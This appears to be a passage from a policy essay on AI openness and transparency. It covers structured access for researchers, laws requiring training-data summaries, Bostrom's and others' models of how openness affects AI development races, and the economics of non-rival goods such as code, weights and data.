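A developer can let evaluators test a model without releasing it. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) describes arrangements in which people use an AI system, usually through a cloud service, without receiving its weights. The developer can then block dangerous uses and stop users from removing the restrictions, which it could not do once they had downloaded the model.

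Shevlane was mainly concerned with safe deployment, but the same arrangement can serve research if it gives researchers deep enough access. An auditor who can only send questions and read replies is doing black-box testing. Kroll and colleagues describe this as the least powerful method, because it can show that a system treats two people differently but reveals very little about why. A developer could offer deeper access, for example by letting the auditor study the model's internal activity or retrain a copy on the developer's own machines.

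The European Union requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to provide a form of structured access. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, researchers apply to a national regulator for data that a platform holds privately. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. Their project must also help people understand systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, or assess what platforms do about them. If the regulator approves the request, the platform must provide the data. The platform may ask for changes to the request to protect its security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides. Regulators can also order a platform to explain the design, logic and testing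 of its algorithms.

Researchers have had little time to use this procedure, because the detailed rules took effect only in October 2025. Article 40 also gives researchers easier access to a platform's public data, but some companies have resisted this. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly for obstructing such access.

### Required summaries of training data

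California and the EU require AI developers to publish a description of their training data but not the data itself. California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to generative AI offered to Californians, whether free or paid. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, developers must disclose the data's general sources, purpose and approximate size, among other items. They must also say whether the data includes copyrighted or licensed material. But the law requires only "high-level" information, a term it does not define, and it provides no compliance mechanism, as Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out.

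OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published documents by the deadline, according to Mondaq, which carries articles by law firms. The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes OpenAI's as a short summary that touches on each of the twelve required categories and Anthropic's as more structured. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported that both companies described their data broadly, without details about particular datasets. The documents probably won't show whether a model was trained on a given book or exam question. They may be more useful in court, because a company's public statement that it used copyrighted material could help plaintiffs who have been suing to get that information.

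Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that information about its training data is a trade secret. In March 2026 a court refused to suspend the law but, according to Mondaq, left open whether it is constitutional. xAI appealed. In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, said it expected a ruling later in the year.

The EU's AI Act is more demanding. It requires the developer of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. The Commission's template asks for the names of large public datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, which for most companies means the top 10 per cent by amount of content. A newspaper could therefore learn that a developer had taken a lot from its site, but not which articles. The duty began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 for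 models already on the market, so it is too early to judge compliance as a whole.

The Act exempts developers of open-source models from some other duties. They need not prepare the technical documentation that regulators can request, or the information that other developers must give to companies building on their models. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and share it, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations.

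Under the EU AI Act, open-source developers must still publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy because, according to the Act's preamble, an open-source release does not necessarily reveal much about the data. EU lawmakers thus accepted published weights in place of some paperwork, but not in place of information about training data. The difference between open-weight and fully open models supports their decision, since open-weight models can be released without their training data.

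These summaries are the developer's own account, a weakness they share with the answers developers give to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose. A developer could commit cryptographically to its dataset at the time of training, so that a court or regulator could later compare the summary with the data, but neither law requires this.

### Who chooses the auditors

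Supporters of open source reply that private checks depend on whoever grants access. A developer can choose friendly auditors, limit what they examine and end the arrangement when it dislikes the findings. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the platform, saying that their methods violated users' privacy. That same year an Italian researcher found that a dataset Facebook had given to academics left out about half of its American users. The researcher noticed because the figures disagreed with a report the company had published.

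Gatekeepers also influence which questions get asked. The welfare office could prove that it applied one rule to everyone without mentioning translated forms. With a published system, outsiders can look for problems that nobody specified in advance, as Xiao and Aranguri did when they searched Olmo 2's training data for unexpected behaviours.

Defenders of private checks can answer that the law doesn't have to leave these choices to the developer. Under Article 40, researchers propose the questions, a regulator decides who qualifies, and the results must be public. Vetted researchers can also study material that no company could lawfully publish, such as users' private records, so without a gatekeeper they would sometimes, realistically, have no access. Commitments add some protection against a company that shows its auditors one system and runs another.

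This answer is convincing about developers, but it gives the regulator control over access instead. Regulators may be slow, short of staff, or reluctant to embarrass a government that runs the system. The charity's volunteer programmer would not qualify under Article 40 unless she joined a research organisation. Private checks therefore seem strongest for decisions about individuals, where the records are sensitive and people can specify in advance what the operator must prove. They are a poorer substitute for publication in open-ended research on why a model behaves as it does, because researchers often don't know what to ask until they have explored the data.

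## The argument that openness mainly spreads existing techniques

Publishing a system for researchers also spreads existing techniques, which Bostrom expected to be the main short-term effect of openness. He defined openness as a developer promptly releasing all its relevant source code and publishing freely about its algorithms and ideas. He did not treat the release of trained weights as a separate question. He considered three periods and reached a different conclusion about each.

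### Three time scales

In the short term there isn't time for new research, so openness can affect only how widely people use existing techniques. Using software or knowledge of an algorithm doesn't leave less of it for others, so releasing it lets more people use it at little extra cost. Bostrom thought the effect would be positive but small, since so much was already public.

To call it positive, he had to assume that faster use of AI is good. He pointed out that road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year and that self-driving vehicles might eventually prevent most of these deaths. He compared job losses from AI to those from earlier automation, which brought hardship at first and large gains later. He allowed exceptions, such as code for autonomous weapons, which he had not heard anyone propose publishing. But most basic AI research has many uses, so a developer can rarely limit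 a release to the good ones.

In the medium term, which is long enough for people to do new research and apply it, the effect of openness depends on whether it is voluntary or imposed on everyone. If one laboratory chooses to be open, others can build on its work and still have much the same reasons to invest. Bostrom's best guess was that this speeds up progress, especially in theory and in methods of production. A law or strong social norm that made every developer open up might reduce the profits that pay for research, but it would also reduce duplicated work and patent disputes. He could not say whether progress would be faster or slower as a result. His guess that openness speeds up progress therefore does not cover a legal duty to publish algorithms, which some supporters of transparency want.

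The long term here means the period up to the arrival of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Bostrom judged openness over this period by whether it would help make such systems do what their designers intend and ensure that whoever controls them serves the common good. Faster progress matters a great deal to someone who cares mainly about people alive today, because almost 1 per cent of them die each year and advanced AI might extend their lives. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should worry more about having too little time to prepare. But Bostrom expected a modest increase in openness to change the speed of progress only modestly, and he was more concerned about the gap between competitors.

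### Losing the option to pause

Developers differ in their algorithms, data and computing power. If they all share the same algorithms, only the other two differences remain, so more developers end up close to the leading ones.

Bostrom considered a case in which the leading developer can design an essential safeguard only after finishing the rest of the system, and needs six months to do it. A leader who is a year ahead can do the work and still finish first, but one who is only two months ahead must either skip it or let a less careful rival overtake. The same problem arises if safety reduces performance, for example by making the system run a hundred times slower. A developer with a long lead could accept this handicap for a while and use the time to find a better method or negotiate limits with others. If many developers are near the front, at least one will probably go ahead without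 safeguards, and it is harder for them all to agree on restraint.

Scott Alexander had made a similar argument in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a Slate Star Codex essay responding to the founding of OpenAI. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes his designs while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the system on. Publication therefore lets the most careless person in the world decide when the AI is used. Alexander was mainly worried about a sudden jump from weak to superhuman AI, and he conceded that OpenAI's plan made more sense if progress was gradual. Bostrom's version does not require such a sudden jump, but it assumes that whoever finishes first gains lasting influence over what follows.

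### Who gains power from shared ideas

OpenAI founders Elon Musk and Sam Altman argued almost the opposite, saying that many widely available AIs would protect people better than one powerful AI with a single owner. Bostrom agreed that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits. But he doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check, because developers who build on the same code may all copy the same flaw. He also worried that a world with many powerful actors would be bad at solving shared problems. For example, if a destructive microbe became cheap to engineer and very expensive to defend against, each additional actor with the technology would make the microbe's release more likely.

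Openness also affects which developers are likely to win. In a closed field, every group has to discover everything for itself, which strongly favours large groups. Bostrom illustrates this with a small model in which an AI requires k key ideas and each researcher discovers any particular idea at an average rate of r per year. The chance that a lone researcher finds a particular idea within y years is p = 1 − e^(−ry). For a group of n researchers working together, it is q = 1 − e^(−rny). Building the AI requires all k ideas, so the lone researcher's chance of success is p^k and the group's is q^k, which makes the group (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher.

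Suppose that r is 0.1, the group has ten members and everyone works for one year.

| Ideas needed | Lone researcher's chance | Group's chance | Group's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63.2% | 6.6 times |
| 2 | 0.9% | 40.0% | 44 times |
| 5 | 0.0008% | 10.1% | about 12,900 times |

If an AI needs five ideas and nobody publishes, each competitor must find all five, and the group is about 12,900 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If other people have already published four of them, everyone needs only one more and the advantage shrinks to 6.6. (It is less than ten because members of the group sometimes find the same idea twice.)

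Any one lone researcher is still less likely to succeed than the group, but there may be many of them. If a hundred work separately in the closed field, the chance that at least one succeeds within the year is less than 0.1 per cent. With four ideas published, at least one of the hundred will almost certainly succeed within the year, and the odds are ten to one that one of them succeeds before the group does.

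Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic. It applies when computing power is plentiful and only an idea is missing. If computing power is scarce, open algorithms favour whoever has the most of it, usually rich companies and governments. He did not know whether ideas or computing power would be the bottleneck, so he did not conclude whether openness would strengthen or weaken those who already hold power.

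### Verdicts on each form of openness

Bostrom gave separate verdicts on the different things a developer might open.

| What the developer opens | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, source code and, for the most part, data | Good now, possibly dangerous in the final stages | Narrows the gap between rivals |
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Good, if they reveal little else | Lets outsiders contribute to safety |
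| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Helps society prepare but may intensify the race |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good | Builds trust, and rivals who expect to benefit have less reason to hurry |

The last two rows of the table bear most directly on transparency. To prepare for advanced AI, the public needs to know what systems can do, what developers expect them to do next and what the developers intend. Code adds little to this. A government that wants to retrain lorry drivers in time needs a good estimate of when lorries will drive themselves, and it can get one without reading the software. Bostrom thought that openness about capabilities makes state control more likely, because a government can see when to step in, while publishing code makes it less likely, because there is less to take over.

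This is a strong objection to the claim that the public needs open code to plan ahead, but it has less force against other arguments for transparency. The claimant whose housing benefit is delayed wants to know how the program treated her, and she can't learn that from a forecast or a statement of goals. Bostrom was writing about the global strategic effects of openness and did not weigh its value to people who want to challenge particular decisions.

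In her reply, *Clopen AI*, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) argued that papers and data are more useful to researchers than code, and less dangerous, because it is hard to rebuild a working system from a paper. She thought releasing all the code for a human-level AI would be extremely unsafe. She suggested publishing the objective function, which defines the system's goal, but withholding the optimisation code that makes the system good at achieving it. People could then check whether the goal was acceptable without being able to copy the system.

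In the housing-benefit example, the charity would have learned under her proposal that the office had trained its model to match investigators' past findings of fraud, which would have been a useful clue. The proposal works less well for language models, because the objective during most of their training is to predict the next token, which reveals almost nothing about how the finished model will behave.

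### When knowledge of rivals adds to the danger

Bostrom's mixed verdict on capabilities draws on a mathematical model he helped develop. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning team's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

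A team gains 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gains 1 minus the "enmity" between them. When enmity is 1, its maximum, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2, both know this, and enmity is full. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, it scores 1.0, and B can win with any safety level below 0.2. B will take that gamble, because it gains nothing by losing. To stop B from overtaking, A must lower its safety level to 0.3, the gap between their capabilities, and its AI will then cause a disaster 70 per cent of the time. If shared algorithms halved the gap, A would have to lower its safety level to 0.15, and the risk would rise to 85 per cent.

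Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. In one, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, which they considered close to the state of AI research at the time. In another, each team knows only its own. In the third, everyone knows everything. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Highest possible capability | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
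|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, a race is never more dangerous when teams know nothing about capabilities than when they know something. With two teams, full enmity and a maximum capability of 2, a team that knows nothing expects to win half the time. Cutting its safety by one percentage point would raise its chance of winning by half a point, but its AI would also fail one point more often in the half of races it wins, so it has no reason to start cutting. Once teams learn their own capabilities, the weaker ones cut safety to compensate. If they also know each other's, the leader cuts safety whenever the runner-up is close.

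The model's formulas only partly support the claim for which Bostrom cited the model, that transparency about capabilities would be expected to worsen the race even if it revealed nothing about how to build an AI. When enmity is 0.5 and the maximum capability is 1, the risk of disaster is 56 per cent if teams know only their own capability, but 42 per cent if they know every team's.

The claim also depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) replaced this rule with one in which a higher score only improves the odds. In their version, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. Rivals who compare their capabilities may discover that they are far apart and then compete less. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note that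 uncertainty about Germany's progress helped drive the American atomic bomb project, and they quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to matter most when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, and least when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. If AI advances mainly because developers build larger versions of known systems, it may be closer to the first, more dangerous case. The model cannot show whether AI does advance this way, so it supports caution about publishing capabilities but not secrecy in general.

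### Whether a narrower gap is always worse

The race model can also show when openness might make a race safer. Only the differences between teams affect who wins, and sharing algorithms reduces those differences, so it acts like lowering the maximum capability. With two teams at full enmity who know each other's strength, halving the maximum from 2 to 1 raises the risk from 42 to 67 per cent. But Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing technologies and discoveries as a way to build trust, which reduces enmity. If enmity halves as well, the risk returns to 42 per cent.

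When all teams have full information, the risk for a given number of teams depends only on the ratio of maximum capability to enmity. Openness then makes the race more dangerous if it narrows the capability gap between teams faster than it reduces their enmity, and safer if it does the reverse. Bostrom's argument assumes that the effect on the gap is larger. This is plausible for a company that publishes its code where rivals with no reason to trust it can use it, but he does not measure either effect.

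Other models of such races question whether a long lead is always safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied when states use a technology before they have learned how to limit its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits unless it catches up with the leader, so closing the gap is dangerous, as Bostrom feared. But when hostility is high, a larger gap means more risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of this line of work. A laggard with no other way to win may gamble on an unsafe system.

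*The IAEA Solution*, a paper from the research centre GovAI, describes how sharing could even prevent a race. A leader offers some of its other discoveries to a laggard, who agrees in return not to pursue a particular dangerous technology, and both do better by keeping the agreement. This supports selective sharing but may count against publication, because a leader who has already published its discoveries has nothing left to offer.

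### Whether the techniques would have spread anyway

Bostrom compared a release with what would have happened without it, and called the short-term effect small. Suppose a hundred firms could use a new training method, and eighty of them would learn it within a year anyway, from published papers and from staff who change jobs. If publishing the code brings the number to ninety, the release has added ten. If nobody published papers and only twenty firms would otherwise have learned the method, the same release would add seventy.

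The first situation was close to the truth in 2016, when the leading companies published much of their work. It is less true now that OpenAI and others keep the methods behind their best models private. A detailed release from one of them would probably spread more than a similar release did then. Bostrom's word "small" therefore applies to the conditions of 2016 rather than to openness in general.

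A similar assumption limits his long-term worry. He argued that if truly dangerous AI is still far off, other developers will have learned today's techniques by the time it arrives, whether or not anyone publishes them now. Publishing them would therefore do little to narrow the final race. If the field is open near the end of that race, developers may lose the option to pause, but it doesn't follow that any particular release today is harmful. Openness today could still lead to openness then if it becomes a custom or a promise that developers find hard to abandon.

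The race has also narrowed for reasons besides publication. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a forum post that cites Bostrom, argued that OpenAI's arrival gave Google's DeepMind a close competitor and so made DeepMind more dangerous. It added that OpenAI's published results would help others catch up, but complete secrecy would have avoided only this second problem.

### Opening now and closing later

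A developer might therefore publish freely while the stakes are low and stop before publication becomes dangerous. Bostrom took this plan seriously but noted that it undermines one of the main reasons for openness, the hope that it will prevent a single company from keeping the benefits of advanced AI to itself. If the company can close whenever it likes, its present openness doesn't guarantee that it will share anything later, and rivals have no more reason to slow down than before.

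OpenAI's history illustrates the problem. In an interview at the company's launch in December 2015, Altman said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. A Slate Star Codex essay quoted the interview, and in early January 2016 his co-founder Ilya Sutskever responded to the essay in an email to Musk, Altman and another colleague, writing that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI gets closer. Musk later sued OpenAI, alleging that it had become a closed subsidiary of Microsoft in all but name. OpenAI then published the email to show that Musk had understood its mission did not require open-sourcing human-level AI. Fortune (2024) reported that the emails showed he had approved the idea.

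Sutskever's reasoning was close to Bostrom's, and it may have been sound. But outsiders had heard only the public promise and did not know about the private plan, so they could not have known how long the openness would last. The policy changed again with gpt-oss. Willison (2025) reports that Altman said six months before that release that the company needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone there agreed.

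A developer can change its release policy in either direction, but it cannot take back a file that others have copied. Bostrom argued in a footnote that if it is easier to go from closed to open than the reverse, a developer who starts out open gives up something valuable. This favours delay when someone is unsure whether a release is dangerous. It is a weak reason to withhold things that are plainly useful and safe, because delay also deprives people of their use.

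Developers can make a promise of shared benefits more credible without publishing code. Bostrom suggested that rival developers could own shares in one another, set up joint research ventures or pledge to collaborate, and that a neutral third party could monitor their progress. Such arrangements would reduce enmity in the race model without closing the gap between developers, but they would not help outsiders who want to examine a system.

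### Replies about computing power

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had started a petition for transparency in AI, answered Alexander's essay in March 2016 with *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. Hibbard (2016) predicted that the first human-level AI would need more computing power than all but a few institutions could afford. Open code might help Dr. Amoral, he argued, but such a large project would be hard to hide, and governments could stop it if the public insisted. Hibbard also asked how anyone could know that Dr. Good was good without seeing his work. He compared secret AI to Volkswagen's emissions software, which did something different from what the company claimed. Above all, he feared that companies would use AI to manipulate people through ordinary conversation.

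The Volkswagen case is a good argument against taking a company's word, but it is weaker evidence for publishing code, since researchers uncovered the deception by measuring exhaust on the road. Hibbard's point about computing power has held up better. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), Alexander, by then neutral about open weights, reconsidered his early objection to OpenAI's plan. He explains that he and others had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, because they did not yet understand the importance of computing power and large-scale training. On that assumption, anyone with a copy could become a leading developer. In practice, he writes, people can use an open-weight model but not improve on it.

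He overstates this a little, since users can fine-tune a model and some developers also publish their training methods. But the correction still weakens Bostrom's key-ideas model as a description of the present, because a lone researcher who learns the last missing idea cannot train a leading model without a great many processors.

The correction does less to weaken the argument about pausing. That argument requires only that a leader have one careless rival with enough computing power, and shared training methods would help the few companies with that much computing power catch up with one another. Alexander estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones. Bostrom imagined that a leader might need the same amount of time for its final safety work, which would use up the whole lead. Alexander's estimate also doesn't measure the gap between closed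 developers, which may be much smaller.

The two halves of Bostrom's argument apply to different kinds of release today. Open weights without training methods fit his short-term claim, because they give more people an existing capability but leave most of them unable to build the next one. Detailed training methods fit his long-term worry better, because the rivals best placed to use them already own the computers needed to train models. These methods are also among the things researchers most need to find out why a model behaves as it does.

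## The economics of goods that can be copied freely

Economists have built much of the theory of innovation on the fact that software and ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. This explains why free release can bring large benefits at almost no extra cost, and why a company that releases everything may struggle to pay for its next invention.

### Rivalry and excludability

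In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), the economist Paul Romer sorted goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents someone else's. For example, a graphics processor training one company's model cannot train another's at the same time. A good is excludable if its owner can stop others from using it. Rivalry depends only on the nature of the good, while excludability also depends on the law and available technology. Romer's example was program code, which an owner can protect with encryption, copy protection or a legal ban on copying.

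| | The owner can shut others out | The owner cannot easily shut others out |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Chips, an engineer's time | A parking space at a shopping centre, the attention of volunteers who maintain a free program |
| **Non-rival** | Private code, secret ideas, weights on a company's servers, user data in its databases | Released code, published ideas, downloadable weights, public datasets |

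The parking space is also Romer's example. The shopping centre could in principle charge for it, but policing the car park would cost more than it is worth.

When a developer releases its code, ideas, data or weights, it moves them from the left of the bottom row to the right. The top row doesn't change, so a firm that downloads the weights still needs chips to run them and engineers to build something with them. Skills also belong in the top row. Romer pointed out that teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first, whereas copying a design costs almost nothing compared with creating it. A published training recipe is a design in this sense, but knowing how to keep thousands of processors working together for weeks is closer to a skill, and a firm that lacks it has to hire or train people.

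The two columns overlap. Employees change jobs and take ideas with them, and a product can reveal something about how its maker built it. Romer therefore called technology a "partially excludable" good. A developer that releases weights under a restrictive licence keeps some legal control over them, but it can do little about copies it never sees on private machines.

### Why markets underpay for ideas

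In a 1962 paper on the economics of invention, Kenneth Arrow argued that competitive markets spend too little on producing knowledge. An inventor pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, because buyers and rivals can reuse what they learn. Research is also risky, and an inventor who could insure fully against failure would have less reason to try to succeed.

Knowledge is also hard to sell. If a small company finds a way to train models with a tenth less computing power, customers will not agree to a price before seeing the method, but they have no need to pay once they have seen it. A patent or confidentiality agreement can solve this problem, but it keeps people from using something that everyone could use at once. Arrow concluded that society would make the best use of knowledge if it were free apart from the cost of passing it on. Because inventors would then earn nothing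 from it, he thought governments and other bodies that do not depend on profits would have to pay for much of the research.

Romer asked what the same property means for economic growth. In his example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a hard disk that holds 20 megabytes, and one factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 of them a year. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can use the same design in both. If it had also spent twice as long on the design, the disk might have held 30 megabytes. Two factories making that disk would produce three times the original storage from twice the inputs.

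To put this as a formula, let A stand for designs, X for all the rival inputs (factories, workers and materials) and F(A, X) for output. Doubling the rival inputs doubles output:

F(A, 2X) = 2 × F(A, X)

If better designs also raise output, then doubling everything more than doubles it:

F(2A, 2X) > 2 × F(A, X)

Economists call this increasing returns to scale. Jones (2019) explains why it matters for living standards in *Paul Romer*, a review of the work that won Romer a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics. An extra computer makes one worker more productive, but the code for the first spreadsheet could help any number of workers. Romer often used the example of oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, salts and sugar in the right proportions that saves children with diarrhoea. Once somebody had worked out the recipe, it could save any number of children each year.

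The same formula shows why firms under perfect competition cannot recover the cost of designs. Competition pushes the price of a disk down to the cost of making one more. At that price, revenue covers only workers' wages and the interest on the factory, leaving nothing for the 10,000 hours of design work. A firm that expected this would not do the work. Romer concluded that private invention depends on firms having some power to charge more than the cost of production. Even then, in his model, too few skilled people work in research, partly because inventors are not paid for what later inventors learn from them.

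### A program for a hundred people

A small example shows how much the price matters. Suppose a program costs 2,000 dollars to write and nothing to copy, and 100 people could use it. It is worth 1 dollar to the first person, 2 dollars to the second, and so on up to 100 dollars.

If the program is free, all 100 people use it and gain 5,050 dollars between them, while the developer earns nothing and loses 2,000. If the developer charges everyone the same price, 50 or 51 dollars brings in the most money. At 50 dollars, the 51 people who value the program at that much or more buy it, and the developer earns 2,550. The other 49 go without, although serving them would have cost nothing, and the 1,225 dollars of value they would have gained is lost.

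| Price | People served | Users' gain after paying | Developer's revenue | Value lost | Total gain minus the cost of writing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 100 | $5,050 | $0 | $0 | $3,050 |
| $28 | 73 | $2,628 | $2,044 | $378 | $2,672 |
| $50 | 51 | $1,275 | $2,550 | $1,225 | $1,825 |
| Never written | 0 | $0 | $0 | $5,050 | $0 |

In economics, static efficiency means making the best use of what already exists, so once someone has written a program, the best price for it is zero. Dynamic efficiency means keeping up the rate at which people invent new things. A price of zero is a poor choice by that standard if it means nobody writes the program, or the one after it.

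The 1,225 dollars of value is the only loss, since the 2,550 dollars that buyers pay goes to the developer. The lowest whole-dollar price that covers the developer's costs is 28 dollars, which would shut out 27 people and reduce the loss to 378 dollars. Charging each customer a different price would reduce it further, and software companies approximate this with free tiers and student discounts. Alternatively, a government or charity could pay the 2,000 dollars and give the program away. That gives the best result in the table, but the funder has to know in advance that the program is worth more than it costs.

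### Schumpeter's trade-off

An argument dating back to Joseph Schumpeter's writing of the 1940s accepts that monopoly prices keep some people from using today's products, because monopoly profits fund tomorrow's. Bostrom used this reasoning to explain why compulsory openness might slow AI research. He added that openness could still be worthwhile if progress slowed only a little, since the gain from wider use could outweigh the loss. The loss from a large slowdown would probably far exceed that gain, especially over a long period.

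As a rough estimate, ten such programs sold at 50 dollars each bring a total net gain of 18,250 dollars, while six free ones bring 18,300. A rule that made every program free would therefore leave people better off if at least six in ten still got written, and worse off if only five did. This calculation overstates the rule's benefit if later programs build on earlier ones, since each missing program then delays others. It understates the benefit if programmers can build on free code more easily than on code they must license, which is one of the main claims of the open-source movement.

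Arrow also gave a reason to doubt that monopolies innovate most. A company that already earns 2,550 dollars from a program gains only 450 by replacing it with one that earns 3,000. A newcomer would gain the full 3,000, so it has a stronger reason to invent, as long as it can protect the invention. The two arguments support some protection for new ideas but not for companies that already dominate a market, and neither shows how much protection is enough.

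### What still pays for open research

Developers have reasons to innovate even when they cannot charge for the result. Bostrom discussed several, and some apply better than others to an AI model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

A company that does original research trains its staff to understand and use other people's discoveries, an ability economists call absorptive capacity. The company therefore benefits even if it gives its own results away. This is a good reason to run a research group but a weaker reason to pay for a very large training run, because staff can learn a great deal from smaller ones.

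Another is lead time, since copying an idea takes work and its originator may have the market to itself for a while. If the program's 2,550 dollars of revenue came in evenly over ten months and rivals needed eight months to write their own version, the developer would have earned 2,040 dollars by then and covered its costs. The originator can also profit from being the first to know that a technology has become possible, for example by investing in companies that will benefit.

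A developer keeps its lead over rivals longer after publishing an idea than after releasing a finished model. A rival that reads a paper still has to write the code and train a model, but a hosting company that downloads weights can start selling access almost at once. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, and competing on price and speed. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. The number of sellers matters less than who controls the price. Five services offered Anthropic's closed model Claude Sonnet 4, but all of them charged the same.

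A company may also own something that becomes more valuable when the idea spreads. Bostrom's example is a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore. Its rivals can copy the method, but the company still profits from the ore on its own land. Similarly, a software firm can give away a program and sell support for it. Chipmakers and data centre owners can expect more business when capable AI models are free, which gives Nvidia a commercial reason to campaign against restrictions on open weights. Some developers, such as Alibaba and Mistral, release certain models and sell access to others.

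The last reason is reputation. In the early 2000s, Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole argued that programmers contribute to open-source projects partly to show potential employers what they can do. This incentive is strongest when the people they want to impress can see the work and judge their skill from it. Bostrom saw the same motive among AI researchers, who prefer employers that let them publish. He expected it to be strongest among the most talented young researchers, because they have the most to gain from being noticed. A laboratory that wants to hire them therefore has a selfish reason to avoid secrecy, although it could still patent what it publishes.

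Reputation rewards some kinds of openness more than others. A clever algorithm in a conference paper shows its author's talent, while a careful record of where 3 billion documents came from takes months and impresses fewer people. The desire for reputation therefore probably produces more papers than datasheets. It can also motivate volunteers to write an encryption library in their evenings, but it doesn't pay for the electricity needed to train a leading model. Companies, rather than universities, non-profits or individuals, made all the heavily used models in Nagle and Yue's data, both open and closed. Nagle and Yue find it puzzling that companies spend so much on models they then give away. Of the reasons above, only selling a related product seems likely to bring in enough money to pay for such a model, and that reason lasts only as long as the company expects the product to profit from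 the release.

### When free work displaces paid work

Open research funded by a single donor may slow progress, even though other developers can still charge for their work. Gilles Saint-Paul showed this in 2003 with a model of economic growth, which Bostrom summarises. In the model, a philanthropist's free inventions can displace so much commercial invention that growth and welfare both fall. This happens only under some assumptions about the economy, and other economists have criticised the model.

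His model follows a whole economy over time, but the program can show how displacement works. Suppose a charity spends 1,000 dollars on a simpler free version that gives each user half the value of the commercial one. The person who values the commercial program at 100 dollars now gets 50 dollars' worth for free, and will pay at most 50 for the better version. Everyone else's limit also halves. The commercial developer can now earn at most 1,275 dollars, less than the 2,000 it would cost to write the program, so the developer doesn't write it. Everyone uses the free version and gains 2,525 dollars in total, or 1,525 after the charity's costs. Without the charity, the commercial program would have produced a net gain of 1,825.

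Changing one assumption can reverse this result. If the charity could write its version for 500 dollars, its gift would produce a net gain of 2,025 dollars. The gift would also do good if the developer would not have written the commercial program anyway, or if the charity paid for a tool that helps commercial developers instead of a product that competes with them. The last case is consistent with Bostrom's guess that voluntary openness helps most with theory and methods of production.

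The argument suggests that AI releases such as Pythia, which researchers study but few businesses would buy, pose little threat to commercial models. A free model that nearly matches the best commercial ones is a more serious competitor. But closed models took about 96 per cent of the revenue in Nagle and Yue's data for mid-2025, so free alternatives had not come close to displacing them on that platform. Free models may have forced closed developers to charge less, but that is harder to observe.

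### Data and the cost to privacy

Data is also non-rival, but using it more widely can harm the people it describes. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argued that society can gain a great deal when many firms use the same data, but that firms left to themselves will share too little of it because they fear that a better-informed rival will replace them.

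Suppose three companies each hold 1,000 medical scans. If they share them, each can train its model on 3,000 scans instead of 1,000, without anyone taking a new scan. Even if the better diagnoses are worth $90,000, a company may refuse to share if it expects to lose customers to the other two.

Sharing also reduces the patients' privacy, because three companies now hold scans that only one held before. Sharing is worthwhile if each patient would accept 20 dollars for that loss, but not if each would want 40. Jones and Tonetti proposed giving people property rights over their own data. Patients could then sell the same scan to all three companies, and those who cared most about privacy could decline. In their model, this comes close to the best possible result because the person who decides whether to share is also the one who loses privacy.

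The proposal depends on people being able to judge what they are giving up. Few patients could put a sensible price on the chance that someone will link an anonymous scan to their name ten years from now. One person's records may also reveal something about others, as a genetic test does about a brother or sister, and the seller has no reason to consider their loss of privacy.

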